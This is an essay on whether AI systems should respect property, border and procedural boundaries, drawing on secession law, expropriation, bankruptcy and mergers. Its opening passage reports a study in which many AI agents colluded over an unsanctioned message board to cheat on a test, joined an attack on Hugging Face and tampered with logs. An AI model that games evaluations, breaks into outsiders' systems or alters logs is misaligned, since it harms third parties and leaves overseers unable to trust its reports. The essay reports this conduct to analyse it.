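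The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board over the week of July 7–13 to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

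The lack of permission didn't stop those 700 agents. The 500 that didn't join are harder to interpret, because they may have refused or may have been busy with something else. The test also had the agents work on hacking, so we can't use the numbers to estimate how often an office assistant would break into another company's systems.

Researchers could learn more by giving one agent the same task repeatedly and changing only what they tell it about the system's owner. They might say nothing about the owner in some runs, say in others that the owner is an outsider with no part in the test, and say in the rest that the owner has refused entry. If the agent broke in equally often in all three cases, ignorance about the owner would not explain the break-ins. If it stopped only when told of a refusal, it would be treating the lack of one as permission.

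Hundreds of capable agents joined an attack on an outsider's systems without the outsider's consent, so designers can't assume that an agent will stop when it lacks permission.

### How to check that someone has authority

Engineers and lawyers have several ways of checking authority, and each of them leaves something out:

| Check | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Password or other login | Who is probably giving the order | Whether that person may give it |
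| Signed delegation | Which user sent the agent, for what task and until when | Whether the user had the right to delegate, and whether the site's owner agrees |
| Agent identifies itself to the site | Whether the owner accepts or refuses it | Whether the refusal is fair |
| Public register of officeholders | Who officially speaks for a company or state | Recent changes, secret limits and rival claims |
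| Approval by a second person | That one insider isn't acting alone | Collusion, or a mistake both people share |

Tobin South and colleagues developed the signed delegation for AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They would extend the system that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry a credential that identifies it and its user and lists what it may do. The credential is close to the full powers that a diplomat carries. Amazon could see from it that a particular customer had sent the agent to buy batteries, but could still turn the agent away.

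A signed delegation would add little to the sales manager's request, since she would be signing it herself. A second approval would help much more. If every task needed one, staff would soon approve requests without reading them, so it makes sense to require second approvals only for large exports, payments and changes that are hard to reverse.

These checks help an agent that is trying to stay within its authority. None of them would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that breaks in doesn't submit its credentials for checking. Ordinary security is still needed to stop agents that don't try to stay within their authority.

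Official registers of who represents a state are least reliable when power is disputed, which is when states most need them. The UN General Assembly has a committee that examines delegates' credentials, but after Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the committee put off its decision. The ousted government's ambassador kept the seat while the army ran the ministries. If an AI manages a country's electricity grid and two people who both claim to be president send it orders, it can't wait for the committee to decide, and shutting down would hurt everyone. It should keep supplying power to the whole country and refuse either claimant's orders to cut off the cities that support the other.

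## Whether respecting boundaries would freeze injustice

A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 1* told Critch that the theory would be convincing only if it could also identify a "spurious boundary", meaning one that people drew wrongly and ought to cross. The reader's examples included almost all software patents, and national borders that ignore which laws the people on either side want to live under. Other readers shared the worry, and one added that people often say they are "setting a boundary" to manipulate others into respecting a spurious one. Nobody in the thread offered a test for telling real boundaries from spurious ones.

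Without such a test, an AI that guards boundaries will guard many that began in conquest, slavery or fraud. In 1737 agents of the Penn family, who owned the colony of Pennsylvania, produced an old deed that supposedly gave them as much Lenape land as a man could walk in a day and a half. They cleared a path and hired fast runners, one of whom covered more than 60 miles. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it set aside £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Whoever now owns that land or has inherited that money probably has valid legal title to it. An AI that defended every title would protect these gains better than any police force has. It would entrench existing arrangements, making them harder to change whether or not they are just.

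### Colonial lines that became borders

Most African states inherited their borders from European empires. Under the legal rule of *uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess"), colonial borders become international borders on the day of independence, including those that only separated colonies of the same empire. The new states of Spanish America used the rule first. In 1964 the members of the Organization of African Unity, meeting in Cairo, pledged to respect the borders they had at independence.

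Burkina Faso and Mali fought a short war over their border in December 1985. In *Case Concerning the Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986), the International Court of Justice settled where the border ran by looking for the line that French administrators had left behind. This was difficult because France had abolished the colony of Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, in 1932 and restored it in 1947 with its old boundaries, which no surviving text fully described. The judges worked from colonial orders, letters between governors and a French map of the late 1950s.

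The court said the rule exists to prevent "fratricidal struggles" over borders once the colonial power has left. It admitted that the rule seems to conflict outright with the right of peoples to self-determination, but said African states had deliberately chosen stability. That is a fair answer to the governments that made the choice, but a weaker one to the peoples the borders divide, since nobody asked them. Somalia, which wanted to unite with the Somalis of Ethiopia and Kenya, rejected the 1964 pledge. In 1977 it started the kind of war the rule is meant to prevent by invading Ethiopia, and lost.

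In a later case, *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf* criticized the court for treating the African pledge as equivalent to *uti possidetis*. The difference matters for an AI because governments can promise not to fight over a border without agreeing that it is the right one.

There is some evidence that inherited borders keep the peace. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, studied the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century. Most followed older administrative lines, and those that did led to fewer later disputes than the others. This fits Friedman's account of property, since an old provincial line stands out more than a new one does. But states may depart from the old line mainly where they are already fighting, which would make inherited lines look better at keeping the peace than they are. *Sykes-Picot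 and Artificial States* defends existing borders on different grounds. It argues that all borders are artificial to some degree because identity doesn't naturally follow geography, which would mean that there is no natural map to go back to.

### The cost of dividing a people

Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016), in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, estimated the harm colonial borders have done to the peoples they divide. They laid today's borders over a 1959 map of 825 ethnic homelands and counted a homeland as split if at least a tenth of it lay in a second country. By this measure, 28% were split. They then compared violence in split and unsplit homelands, using the locations of more than 64,000 incidents between 1997 and 2013.

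Split homelands had about 57% more incidents, even after the researchers allowed for malaria, diamonds, oil, and distance from the coast and the capital. This increase is about as large as the effect of having oil, according to the American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016). Neighboring armies and militias also entered split homelands more often, and members of split groups faced more discrimination from their governments.

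The comparison works only if the two sets of homelands were alike before the Europeans came. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked elevation, farmland, oil deposits and much else, and found that the only clear differences were in land area and bodies of water.

In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) traced the history of all 107 borders between African countries and found that older political frontiers had directly shaped 66 of them. Europeans signed treaties with African rulers and then claimed everything those rulers governed, so they seldom cut an African state in two. Peoples without a central government were therefore more likely to be divided, and they may have suffered more violence for reasons other than being divided. Paine and colleagues don't dispute the findings of any particular study, and they agree that the borders did harm. But they argue that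 any fixed borders would have divided some groups, because people moved and mixed so much.

Neither study compares keeping a border with moving it, which is the choice people face now. Uniting the Somalis in one state would also put some Ethiopians and Kenyans under a government they don't want, probably after a war. The 57% estimate is good evidence that the present borders do harm, but it doesn't show that redrawing them would do less.

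### Land with a theft in its history

Nozick's theory of property protects present owners only if they acquired their property justly, and it makes each title depend on all the earlier ones. Suppose New Zealand's colonial government confiscated a Māori village's land in 1865 and sold it to a settler, and five honest buyers have owned it since. The government had no right to sell the land, so none of the buyers got a just title, however fairly each paid.

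Nozick therefore added a principle of rectification, under which a society estimates what would probably have happened without the injustice and moves property toward that result. He knew this would be hard to work out, so he suggested a rough substitute: a society might have to make its worst-off group as well off as possible, since its members are the most likely to have lost from past wrongs. He allowed that this might justify a more extensive state for a time. Until somebody has worked out what rectification requires, an AI can't cite Nozick as a reason to protect present property titles.

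Jeremy Waldron offers present owners a stronger defense. He points out that nobody can know what the villagers would have done with the land. They might have sold it in 1900. He also thinks that a claim can fade as other people build their lives around a place. His best-known argument, the supersession thesis, is that circumstances can change so much that justice now requires an arrangement that began unjustly. He restates it in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*.

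Waldron illustrates the thesis with groups that each own a water hole on a savanna. One group starts using another's hole without permission, which is wrong because the intruders have plenty of water of their own. Then a drought dries up every hole except the one they are intruding on. The intruders now have a right to share the water, although they had no right to it before.

His critics have several replies:

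- **The wrong may not be over.** According to Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011), a post on an Indigenous law blog, Sanderson argues that Waldron overlooks wrongs that continue against Indigenous people today. A wrong that continues has had no time to fade.
- **Giving the land back is only one remedy.** Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, accepts that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to get the thing itself back, but not a claim to repair for the wrong. If forty families now live on the village's land, its descendants might receive money or other land.
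- **Some losses may be too serious.** Cara Nine argues that taking a people's land is a wrong that later events can't supersede.

The thesis could also reward wrongdoers who create the new circumstances themselves. An occupying government might move in thousands of settlers so that their needs would later count against removing them. An AI that kept the original owners out in the meantime would help that plan succeed.

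Even if Waldron is right, his thesis doesn't support protecting every property title. In the drought, the intruders are entitled to share the water because they need it now. By the same reasoning, if one family owns a huge sheep farm in a district full of landless people, those people's present needs count against the family's claim. Waldron and Nozick disagree about history, but neither gives an AI a reason to defend every registered title.

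### The right to sell a country's oil

Governments add to these injustices whenever they accept a new dictator's right to do business on a country's behalf. In *Achieving democracy*, Pogge (2001) describes two privileges that other states give to whoever holds power. The resource privilege lets rulers sell a country's oil or minerals and give the buyer full legal ownership. The borrowing privilege lets them take out loans that later governments must repay.

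Pogge compares this with a robbery. If a gang overpowers the guards at a warehouse and sells the goods, the buyer doesn't become their owner. But if the gang overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, courts around the world will protect the buyer's title. The oil money pays for the soldiers who keep the gang in power, and the prospect of getting it encourages more coups. Nigeria, a major oil exporter, had military rulers for most of the years from 1966 to 1999.

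The evidence on oil and dictatorship is mixed. Pogge has cited work by Ricky Lam and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that democracies were less likely to survive in countries with larger resource sectors. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Neither study tests Pogge's claim directly, because nearly every ruler has the resource privilege and there are few without it to compare. Risse disputes Pogge's wider charge against the global order. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, he credits that order with much of the improvement in human welfare over the past 200 years.

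As a remedy, Pogge suggests that young democracies amend their constitutions to bar future unconstitutional rulers from borrowing in the country's name or selling its public property. Lenders and oil companies would then know that they might lose their money. An AI that buys oil for a refinery could apply the same idea by declining to deal with a junta that has just taken power. An AI that policed property would instead protect the tanker carrying the junta's oil from the people who lived above the oil field.

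### What weak enforcement has made possible

People have often changed unjust boundaries by crossing them. People who fled slavery in the United States broke property law, because the law treated them as property. In 1960 four Black students sat at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to leave. Thousands of people elsewhere did the same, and police arrested many for trespass. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 opened the counters to everyone, and the Supreme Court then threw out trespass convictions that were still under appeal.

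Squatters have changed property law too. On the edges of Lima, poor families built houses on land they didn't own, much of it empty state-owned desert. Peru later accepted this, and between 1996 and 2003 it gave titles to more than 1.2 million urban households.

Many legal systems also allow adverse possession, which gives land to someone who has occupied it openly for long enough without the owner taking action. Suppose the period is 12 years. If the owner has a 5% chance each year of noticing and evicting a squatter, the squatter has about a 54% chance of lasting that long. If an AI that monitors the land raises the yearly chance to 50%, the squatter's chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. A 2002 act already has much of this effect in England. The land registry writes to a registered owner when a squatter applies for the title, and the owner can usually block the claim.

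An AI that policed every boundary would end all of these routes to change. It could have locked the door in Greensboro before the students arrived, so there would have been no sit-in for newspapers to report. Kolt warns that perfect enforcement could obstruct law reform and give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the AI agents. Revolt would also become harder if AI systems replaced the soldiers who might refuse to fire.

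However, weak enforcement also helps the powerful. Settlers in the American West squatted on land that Native nations had not given up, and Congress often let them keep it. Ranchers illegally occupy Indigenous reserves in the Amazon today. *Position* notes that where officials enforce the law selectively, people use informal payments and family connections to get around it, which mostly hurts those who have neither. Better enforcement protects whoever the law already favors, whether that is the Indigenous residents of an Amazon reserve or the store in Greensboro.

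### Bargaining without the threat of revolt

A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested that if Neyman's night watchman kept states from threatening war, present property rights might become the last resort instead. The bargaining formula from the river example shows how large this effect could be. The formula also applies within a country if an AI protects property there.

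Suppose landowners and landless farm workers are negotiating a reform that would be worth 10 in total to the two groups. If talks fail today, the workers may revolt, which would leave the owners with 3 and the workers with 1. If an AI prevents revolt, the workers can still strike when talks fail, but the owners would be left with 5. If AI-controlled machines also do the farm work, a strike would do the owners little harm, so failed talks would leave them with 9 and the workers with nothing.

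| Situation | Fallbacks (owners, workers) | Shares (owners, workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can revolt | 3, 1 | 6, 4 |
| An AI prevents revolt, but owners need workers | 5, 1 | 7, 3 |
| An AI prevents revolt and machines do the work | 9, 0 | 9.5, 0.5 |

These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect holds generally. With each step, the two sides together lose less if the talks fail, because their fallbacks are worth more in total, but the workers get a smaller share.

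Neyman's watchman would leave ordinary crime to national authorities, so it probably wouldn't stop a land revolt, though it isn't clear what it would do about a larger one. Another commenter asked whether it would intervene if a state began a genocide against a regional group and the group tried to secede. Neyman hopes the watchman's narrow role will avoid permanent arrangements, so that humanity can settle larger questions later, when it is wiser. But the fallbacks the watchman protects in the meantime will affect who has the power to settle those questions.

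Neyman also wants the watchman to block early claims to space, because today's governments can't speak for future people and don't know what they would be giving away. Both reasons apply to many of the treaties that African rulers signed with Europeans, yet the watchman would defend the borders that resulted from those treaties.

Several writers expect advanced AI to produce something close to the last row of the table. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces human labor will reduce society's incentives to care about people and entrench those who already have power. The essay focuses more on losing the possibility of social change than on gaps in wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to a related argument that if AI does all the work and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, every fortune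 will grow at the same rate and today's inequality will last forever.

Equal rates of return could even make inequality worse. At a return of 10%, someone with $10 million earns $1 million a year and can reinvest most of it. Someone with $100,000 earns $10,000, and if that doesn't cover rent and food, they have to spend some of the $100,000 as well.

In the past, wars, revolutions and careless heirs have broken up many fortunes. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that this could stop happening if AI makes the world more stable or lets people control the wealth they leave behind. A steep global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich gave away far more than they ever have. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals for sharing the gains but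 sets aside how states would raise the money. Raising it may be the harder problem, since people with nothing to fall back on would have little except their votes to help them demand a tax.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz doubts that human property rights would last. He also thinks that if AIs could own property, they would end up with all the capital even if nobody stole from humans. Then today's distribution of wealth would change, but most people would be no better off. An AI that reliably enforced human property rights could make them last, which would appeal to owners but worry everyone else.

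Much of this lock-in doesn't depend on whether AI respects boundaries. In the table, the workers' share falls from 3 to 0.5 because machines replace them, which would happen even if the machines never enforced a property line. This loss is a reason to share the gains from automation, but it doesn't justify an AI entering land without permission.

### Leaving a boundary alone and guarding it

An AI that corrected old injustices itself would be more dangerous than one that left them alone. For example, Spanish missionaries displaced the Ohlone from land near San Francisco Bay, the Mexican government later granted that land to a rancher, and after 1848 American squatters and lawyers took it from the rancher's family. An AI that tried to undo the theft would first have to decide whether to return the land to the Ohlone or to the rancher's family. It might evict people who had paid for their homes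 and done nothing wrong, and nobody could easily stop it if it made a mistake.

Human governments have also abused the power to correct old wrongs. From 2000, Zimbabwe seized most of its white-owned commercial farms. The colonial land seizures behind those holdings were unjust, but the ruling party's allies got many of the best farms, and large numbers of Black farm workers lost their jobs and homes.

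There is a good case for an AI that refrains from crossing boundaries even when it doubts that they are just. This restraint doesn't freeze injustice by itself. Such an AI would not have joined the students' sit-in at the Greensboro lunch counter, but it wouldn't have stopped them either. It would need one exception, which follows from putting persons first. If the law treats a person as property, an AI should not count helping that person escape as violating the owner's boundary.

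Refusing to assist is harder to assess. If a few AI systems had declined to help plan the sit-ins, the students could have managed without them. But if AI systems sold the bus tickets, printed the leaflets and answered the legal questions, a refusal by all of them would be close to policing. Kolt and colleagues accept that civil disobedience is sometimes morally desirable, which is a reason to limit such refusals. Designers could have an AI refuse to help with violence, theft and break-ins without making it refuse to help with every peaceful trespass. They could also let it decline to help the protesters' opponents, and require it to explain the legal rights of anyone who asks.

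The objection therefore defeats the proposal that an AI should defend every existing border and holding, and it counts heavily against an AI that refuses all help to anyone who crosses one. It does not defeat restraint, although restraint alone would not help the Māori villagers' descendants. If they asked, the AI could search the records of 1865 and help them write a claim, while the present owners stayed in their house unless a court ruling or settlement required them to leave.

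## Lawful ways of redrawing boundaries

If a court gave the Māori village its land back, a boundary would move without anyone having trespassed. Supporters of boundaries can therefore answer the charge of entrenchment by saying that an AI should respect both existing boundaries and the procedures for changing them. The strength of this answer depends on who may start a procedure, who decides, who gets compensation and who can correct a mistake. The rules for regions are very different from those for landowners, creditors and shareholders.

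### Who may leave a state

Theories of secession differ mainly on whether a region needs a grievance. Allen Buchanan thinks it does, and he treats leaving without the state's agreement as a last resort, like revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, he accepts three main grounds: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of agreements on self-rule. When the Baltic republics left the Soviet Union in 1991, they could point to its annexation of them in 1940. Buchanan's theory gives governments a reason to behave well, because a just state can't lose territory this way.

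Choice theorists think a region may secede without a grievance. Wellman, in *A Theory of Secession*, argues that any group may leave if both the new state and the remaining one could perform the functions of a state, such as keeping a just peace. He compares this to no-fault divorce, which people can support even if they think too many couples separate. Harry Beran, who bases his view on consent, would let any region secede by majority vote, and then let part of that region secede from it the same way. Under his rule, if Quebec left Canada, the Cree in northern Quebec could vote to stay Canadian.

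A right to secede is hard to limit. *Secession and Political Capacity* argues that Wellman's principle often can't distinguish groups from individuals, so even one person might have that right. Wellman replies that very small groups can seldom run a state.

A rich region might also secede to avoid supporting poorer ones. Wellman answers that a wealthy spouse may divorce a poorer one and still owe support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this comparison fails in an important way, because no court can make a new country pay as it can a former spouse.

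The encyclopedia suggests that each theory suits different circumstances. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and it would have been unreasonable to make Norwegians prove that Sweden had oppressed them. Croatia's secession from Yugoslavia set off a war, and a region should need a much stronger reason to leave when war is likely. This is sensible, but it has the awkward result that a government could weaken a region's claim just by threatening to fight over it.

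### What the courts decided about Quebec and Kosovo

In 1995, 50.6% of Quebec's voters rejected a plan for sovereignty. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave on its own decision. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court found no such right in Canada's constitution or international law. International law gives a right to secede to colonies and to peoples under foreign domination, and possibly to a people whose state denies it any meaningful say, but Quebecers were in none of these positions.

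But the court also held that if a clear majority voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate. The talks would have to cover the rights of minorities and the other provinces, and they could fail. The judges did not say how large a clear majority must be, and said courts would not supervise the political side of the talks. In 2000 Canada's parliament gave the House of Commons the power to judge whether the question and the majority were clear, so one side of the negotiation can decide whether it has to begin.

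Kosovo's leaders declared independence from Serbia in 2008, after years of failed negotiations. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice on whether the declaration broke international law. In *Accordance with international law of the unilateral declaration of independence* (2010), the court answered that it did not, because no general rule forbids such declarations and the UN's special arrangements for Kosovo didn't forbid this one. The duty to respect a state's territory binds other states, and the court did not extend it to people inside the state.

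The court gave a narrow answer, without deciding whether Kosovo was a state, whether other countries were right to recognize it, or whether oppressed peoples have a right to secede. It also noted that the UN Security Council had condemned some declarations of independence because they were connected with unlawful force or similarly grave violations. Crimea's leaders cited the Kosovo opinion when they declared independence in 2014, but Russian troops had already seized the peninsula.

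### Bougainville and Alberta

The island region of Bougainville has come closer than most to leaving a country lawfully. Its war with Papua New Guinea lasted until 1997 and killed nearly 20,000 people. The two sides signed a peace agreement in 2001 that promised a referendum, and 97.7% voted for independence when it was held in 2019. But the agreement gave the final decision to the national parliament, which rejected independence by 81 votes to 25 on December 2, 2026. Xinhua's *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville region's bid for independence* (2026) reports that approval needed 75% of the parliament.

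According to Brucker's *A Turbulent Week for Bougainville* (2026), Australian mediators assured Papua New Guinea's negotiators that the parliamentary vote would prevent secession, while Bougainville's negotiators were led to expect that a clear result would bring international support. The ambiguity helped both sides to sign the peace agreement, but it postponed the main dispute. Under Southern Sudan's 2005 peace agreement, by contrast, the referendum itself decided whether the south would secede. Almost 99% voted to leave in 2011, and the south became independent that July.

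Prime Minister James Marape now proposes 15 years of fuller self-government, after which parliament could consider independence again. According to the Lowy Institute's *Bougainville independence*, he thinks economic self-reliance should come first. Wellman similarly holds that a new state must be able to function, but he wouldn't let the state that stands to lose the territory judge whether the new one can. Bougainville's president, Ishmael Toroama, has vowed to keep pursuing independence, as PINA's *President Toroama vows to pursue Bougainvillle independence after PNG Parliament vote* (2026) reports.

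On October 19, 2026, Albertans voted on whether to stay in Canada or start the legal process for a binding referendum on leaving. About 75% chose to stay, according to preliminary results in BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026). Premier Danielle Smith promised not to call another vote on separation while in office. *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada* (Cournoyer, 2026) reports that support for Canada was overwhelming in First Nations communities. If the province had voted to leave, Beran's rule might have let some of those communities stay in Canada.

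### A road across ten plots

A government can take land from an unwilling owner through expropriation, also called compulsory purchase or eminent domain, if it has a public purpose and pays compensation.

The main argument for this power is the holdout problem. Suppose a road would be worth 15 to a district and has to cross ten plots, each worth 1 to its owner. Buying them all for 10 would leave a surplus of 5. But a road with a gap is useless, so each owner can hold out for 6, the value of the plot plus the whole surplus. The district could afford to pay one owner that much, but if all ten demand it, the land costs 60. Even at 1.6 each, the land would cost 16, which is more than the road is worth, so nobody would build it.

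With compulsory purchase at 1 each, the road goes ahead and the district keeps the whole surplus. The law could instead set the price at 1.25 each, which would give the owners half the surplus. England does this to a small extent by paying people who lose their homes an extra 10%, up to a limit.

However, an owner who refuses to sell may really be attached to the home. If each family values its home at 1.6, the road would destroy more value than it creates, but a government that pays the market price of 1 will build it anyway. Officials can't easily tell an attached owner from one who is bluffing, because both give the same answer.

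In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), some owners were attached to their homes. New London, Connecticut, wanted to redevelop 90 acres next to a new research center of the drug company Pfizer, and expected the project to create more than 1,000 jobs. Most owners sold, but Susette Kelo, who valued her view of the water, and Wilhelmina Dery, who had been born in her house in 1918, refused. Nobody claimed that their homes were in bad condition.

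In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the city. It held that a city may not take one private person's land just to benefit another, but that economic development is a public purpose, even if private companies will use the land. It also declined to require reasonable certainty that the promised benefits would come. One dissent warned that, on this reasoning, "nearly all real property is susceptible to condemnation."

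The dissent in *Kelo* looked stronger after Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving New London and the cleared land stayed largely empty for years. The court had left states free to set stricter limits on takings, and many did, according to FindLaw's *Kelo v. City of New London*. Better review would have helped more than better compensation, since no court had to ask whether the plan was likely to work.

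AI agents could make some expropriations unnecessary. A road builder's agent could make offers along three possible routes at once, each binding only if every owner on that route accepts. Owners who asked too much would lose the sale to owners on another route. Buyers have also hidden who they are to avoid owners holding out for more money. In the 1960s, Disney bought land in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names. An honest agent could keep its client's name confidential, but it shouldn't tell a farmer that the land is for grazing when it is for a road.

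### A firm worth more running than broken up

The road builder's problem is that each landowner can gain by waiting. Creditors of a failing firm can have the opposite problem, because each can gain by acting first.

Suppose a firm is worth 80 if it keeps running and 50 if someone breaks it up and sells the parts. It owes 40 to a bank, which has a claim on particular assets as security, and 60 to six suppliers, who have no security and are owed 10 each. It can't pay everyone, but it is well worth saving:

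| | Firm survives | Firm is broken up |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 80 | 50 |
| Bank gets | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Suppliers get | 40 of 60, or 67% | 10 of 60, or 17% |
| Old shareholders get | Nothing | Nothing |

If the suppliers all wait, each receives about 6.7. But a supplier that wins a quick court judgment and seizes unpledged stock worth 10 is paid in full. If the seizure stops production and the firm collapses, the other five get nothing. Each therefore has a reason to move first. The bank has little reason to wait either, because it gets 40 in both cases and might lose money if a rescue failed.

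Bankruptcy law deals with this by temporarily limiting creditors' control over what they are owed. In the United States, the company can file for bankruptcy itself, or creditors can force it into bankruptcy if it has generally stopped paying its debts. Filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops nearly all attempts to collect. The bank can ask the judge for protection if its collateral is losing value, but it can't simply take the machines.

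Priority then determines who is paid first. The bank stays ahead of the suppliers, and the shareholders come last. If bankruptcy changed this order, the bank or the shareholders would have a reason to start it just to improve their position.

The suppliers still have to agree on a plan, so the holdout problem returns. Suppose the plan gives them all the shares in the rescued firm, worth 40. Five accept, and the sixth demands its full 10. Under American law, a group of creditors accepts a plan if more than half of those voting, holding at least two-thirds of the debt, support it. The sixth supplier therefore has to go along, but it gets about 6.7 under the plan, and the law guarantees it at least what a breakup would have paid, about 1.7.

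A judge can even impose a plan on a whole group that rejects it, if the plan is fair and at least one affected group of creditors accepts it. Among other things, a fair plan can't let the old shareholders keep a stake while suppliers who object aren't paid in full.

All this depends on an estimate that the running firm is worth 80. Managers have a reason to estimate high, since they usually lose their jobs in a breakup. If the firm is really worth 45, the suppliers will recover only 8% by keeping it running, half of what they would get from selling the parts. An AI that values the firm should therefore show its reasoning to the suppliers as well as to the managers who hired it.

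### Merging two companies

A merger removes a boundary between firms. In a typical American merger, the two boards negotiate terms and the shareholders of the company being bought vote on them. A majority can bind the rest, but those who voted no can often ask a court to set a fair price for their shares, a process called appraisal.

Appraisal is a useful but uncertain protection, because experts can disagree by billions of dollars about what a company is worth, even when its shares trade every day. When Michael Dell and his partners bought the computer maker Dell in 2013 for $13.75 a share, some shareholders asked a Delaware court to appraise their shares. A judge decided in 2016 that the shares had been worth $17.62. The state's supreme court overturned that figure the next year because he had given too little weight to the market price.

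If the board refuses to negotiate, a buyer can make a hostile bid by offering to buy the shares directly from shareholders. British rules mostly stop directors from blocking a bid without shareholders' approval. American directors have more power to resist. In 2011 a Delaware judge let the board of Airgas, a company that sold industrial gases, keep a defense that prevented a takeover at $70 a share. Directors who resist a bid are often protecting their own jobs, but Airgas's directors were right about the price, since another buyer paid $143 a share in 2016.

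Competition authorities protect people who have no vote on a merger. Suppose the washing machine factory buys its pump supplier, which also sells to a rival factory. Shareholders of the factory and the supplier may welcome the deal, but the rival could lose its pumps and customers could pay more. An authority can try to block the merger or require the new owner to keep supplying the rival. The supplier's workers usually get no vote, and no compensation beyond what their contracts and labor law provide.

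### Borders have no court above them

The procedures differ most in what happens when somebody refuses:

| | Who may start it | Who decides | Who gets compensation | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secession | Usually a regional government | The region and the state, by agreement | Whoever the agreement names | No court with general power to impose terms |
| Expropriation | A government or a body it authorizes | The government | The owner, usually at market value | A court |
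| Bankruptcy | The company or its unpaid creditors | Groups of creditors and a judge | Creditors, in order of priority | A higher court |
| Merger | The boards, or a hostile bidder | Usually the board and a majority of shareholders | Shareholders, with appraisal for some who object | Courts and competition authorities |

Papua New Guinea had a veto, while Kelo, the sixth supplier and a dissenting Dell shareholder could only object. A court can overrule a landowner because it has authority over both the owner and the city, and the police will carry out its orders. International judges can settle where an old border runs if both states accept their authority, as Burkina Faso and Mali did, but they have no general power to give a region independence.

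Countries can partly fill the gap by writing a right to secede into their constitutions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opposes this because minorities could threaten to leave whenever they lost a vote. Buchanan answers that a constitution can make leaving slow and difficult. Ethiopia's, for example, allows secession only after a supermajority vote and a waiting period. Wellman accepts that a right to leave would give regions more leverage, but thinks this would improve democracies. Still, the right protects a region only as long as the national government obeys the constitution.

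A powerful AI acting as the missing court would decide who counts as a people and which votes are fair, and a region that disagreed with its rulings would have nowhere to appeal. Helping to carry out agreements is a smaller and more promising role. If a rich region agreed to support the poorer remainder of the country for 20 years, treaty-following agents could make the payments even after the region's politicians lost interest. This would help answer the objection to Wellman's divorce comparison, but only if both sides agreed to use such agents and could check how they worked.

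### When those who gain can block the change

An AI that finds a procedure blocked needs to know why. Sometimes the procedure was followed and the request was refused. Papua New Guinea's members of parliament had an interest in keeping Bougainville, and the fear that other regions would follow it probably influenced some of them. But an interested party can have good reasons, as the Airgas board did. An AI working for Bougainville should accept that the region is still part of Papua New Guinea, and can help Bougainville's government prepare for the next round of talks. It could estimate the cost of an independent health service, or draft a proposal for neutral experts, rather than parliament, to judge whether the region was ready.

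In other cases, officials refuse to run a procedure that the law requires. A land ministry might leave a village's claim unprocessed for ten years because the minister's family owns the land. An AI can do much more here without overriding anyone's authority. It can help the villagers sue the ministry, complain to an ombudsman or explain the delay to a newspaper. It should also refuse to help the minister stall the claim with thousands of sham objections, although it may help the family write an honest one.

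The hardest cases are those with no lawful way to change the boundary. The Black farmer in South Africa in 1913 could not buy the field and usually could not vote for a parliament that would change the law. An AI could help him publish his case and organize a peaceful campaign, but if it did no more, he would probably have died before the law changed. The reply that boundaries can change lawfully is convincing for most companies, less so for land, and often weak for borders and for people the law excludes.

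An AI shouldn't redraw a boundary itself when a lawful route fails. If it changed the land registry because it judged the procedure unfair, everyone who lost a dispute would have a reason to persuade it that their procedure had been unfair too.

### Helping a procedure along

An AI may advise people about any of these procedures, including people who want to leave a state. Under the Kosovo opinion, drafting a declaration of independence doesn't in itself break international law, but it may still be dangerous. In 2019, Spain's Supreme Court sentenced nine Catalan leaders to between 9 and 13 years in prison over their attempt to secede. If someone asks an AI for a draft, it should explain that risk. In Bougainville's case, it should also mention that the region's government has promised not to act unilaterally.

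Whether an AI should speed up a procedure depends on why the procedure is slow. A bankrupt firm may lose customers every week, so an AI that sorts 10,000 claims overnight could save jobs. Waiting periods before a referendum give voters time to hear both sides and change their minds. An AI can finish the paperwork early without pressing for an earlier vote.

Procedures that take less work can also favor whoever uses them most. If a city's AI agents can prepare a hundred expropriation cases in an afternoon, the city may start taking land it would once have left alone. The owners need equally good help, for instance to challenge a low valuation. Judges will still have limited time, and if they let one AI check another's filings without reading the filings themselves, their courts would no longer provide much review.

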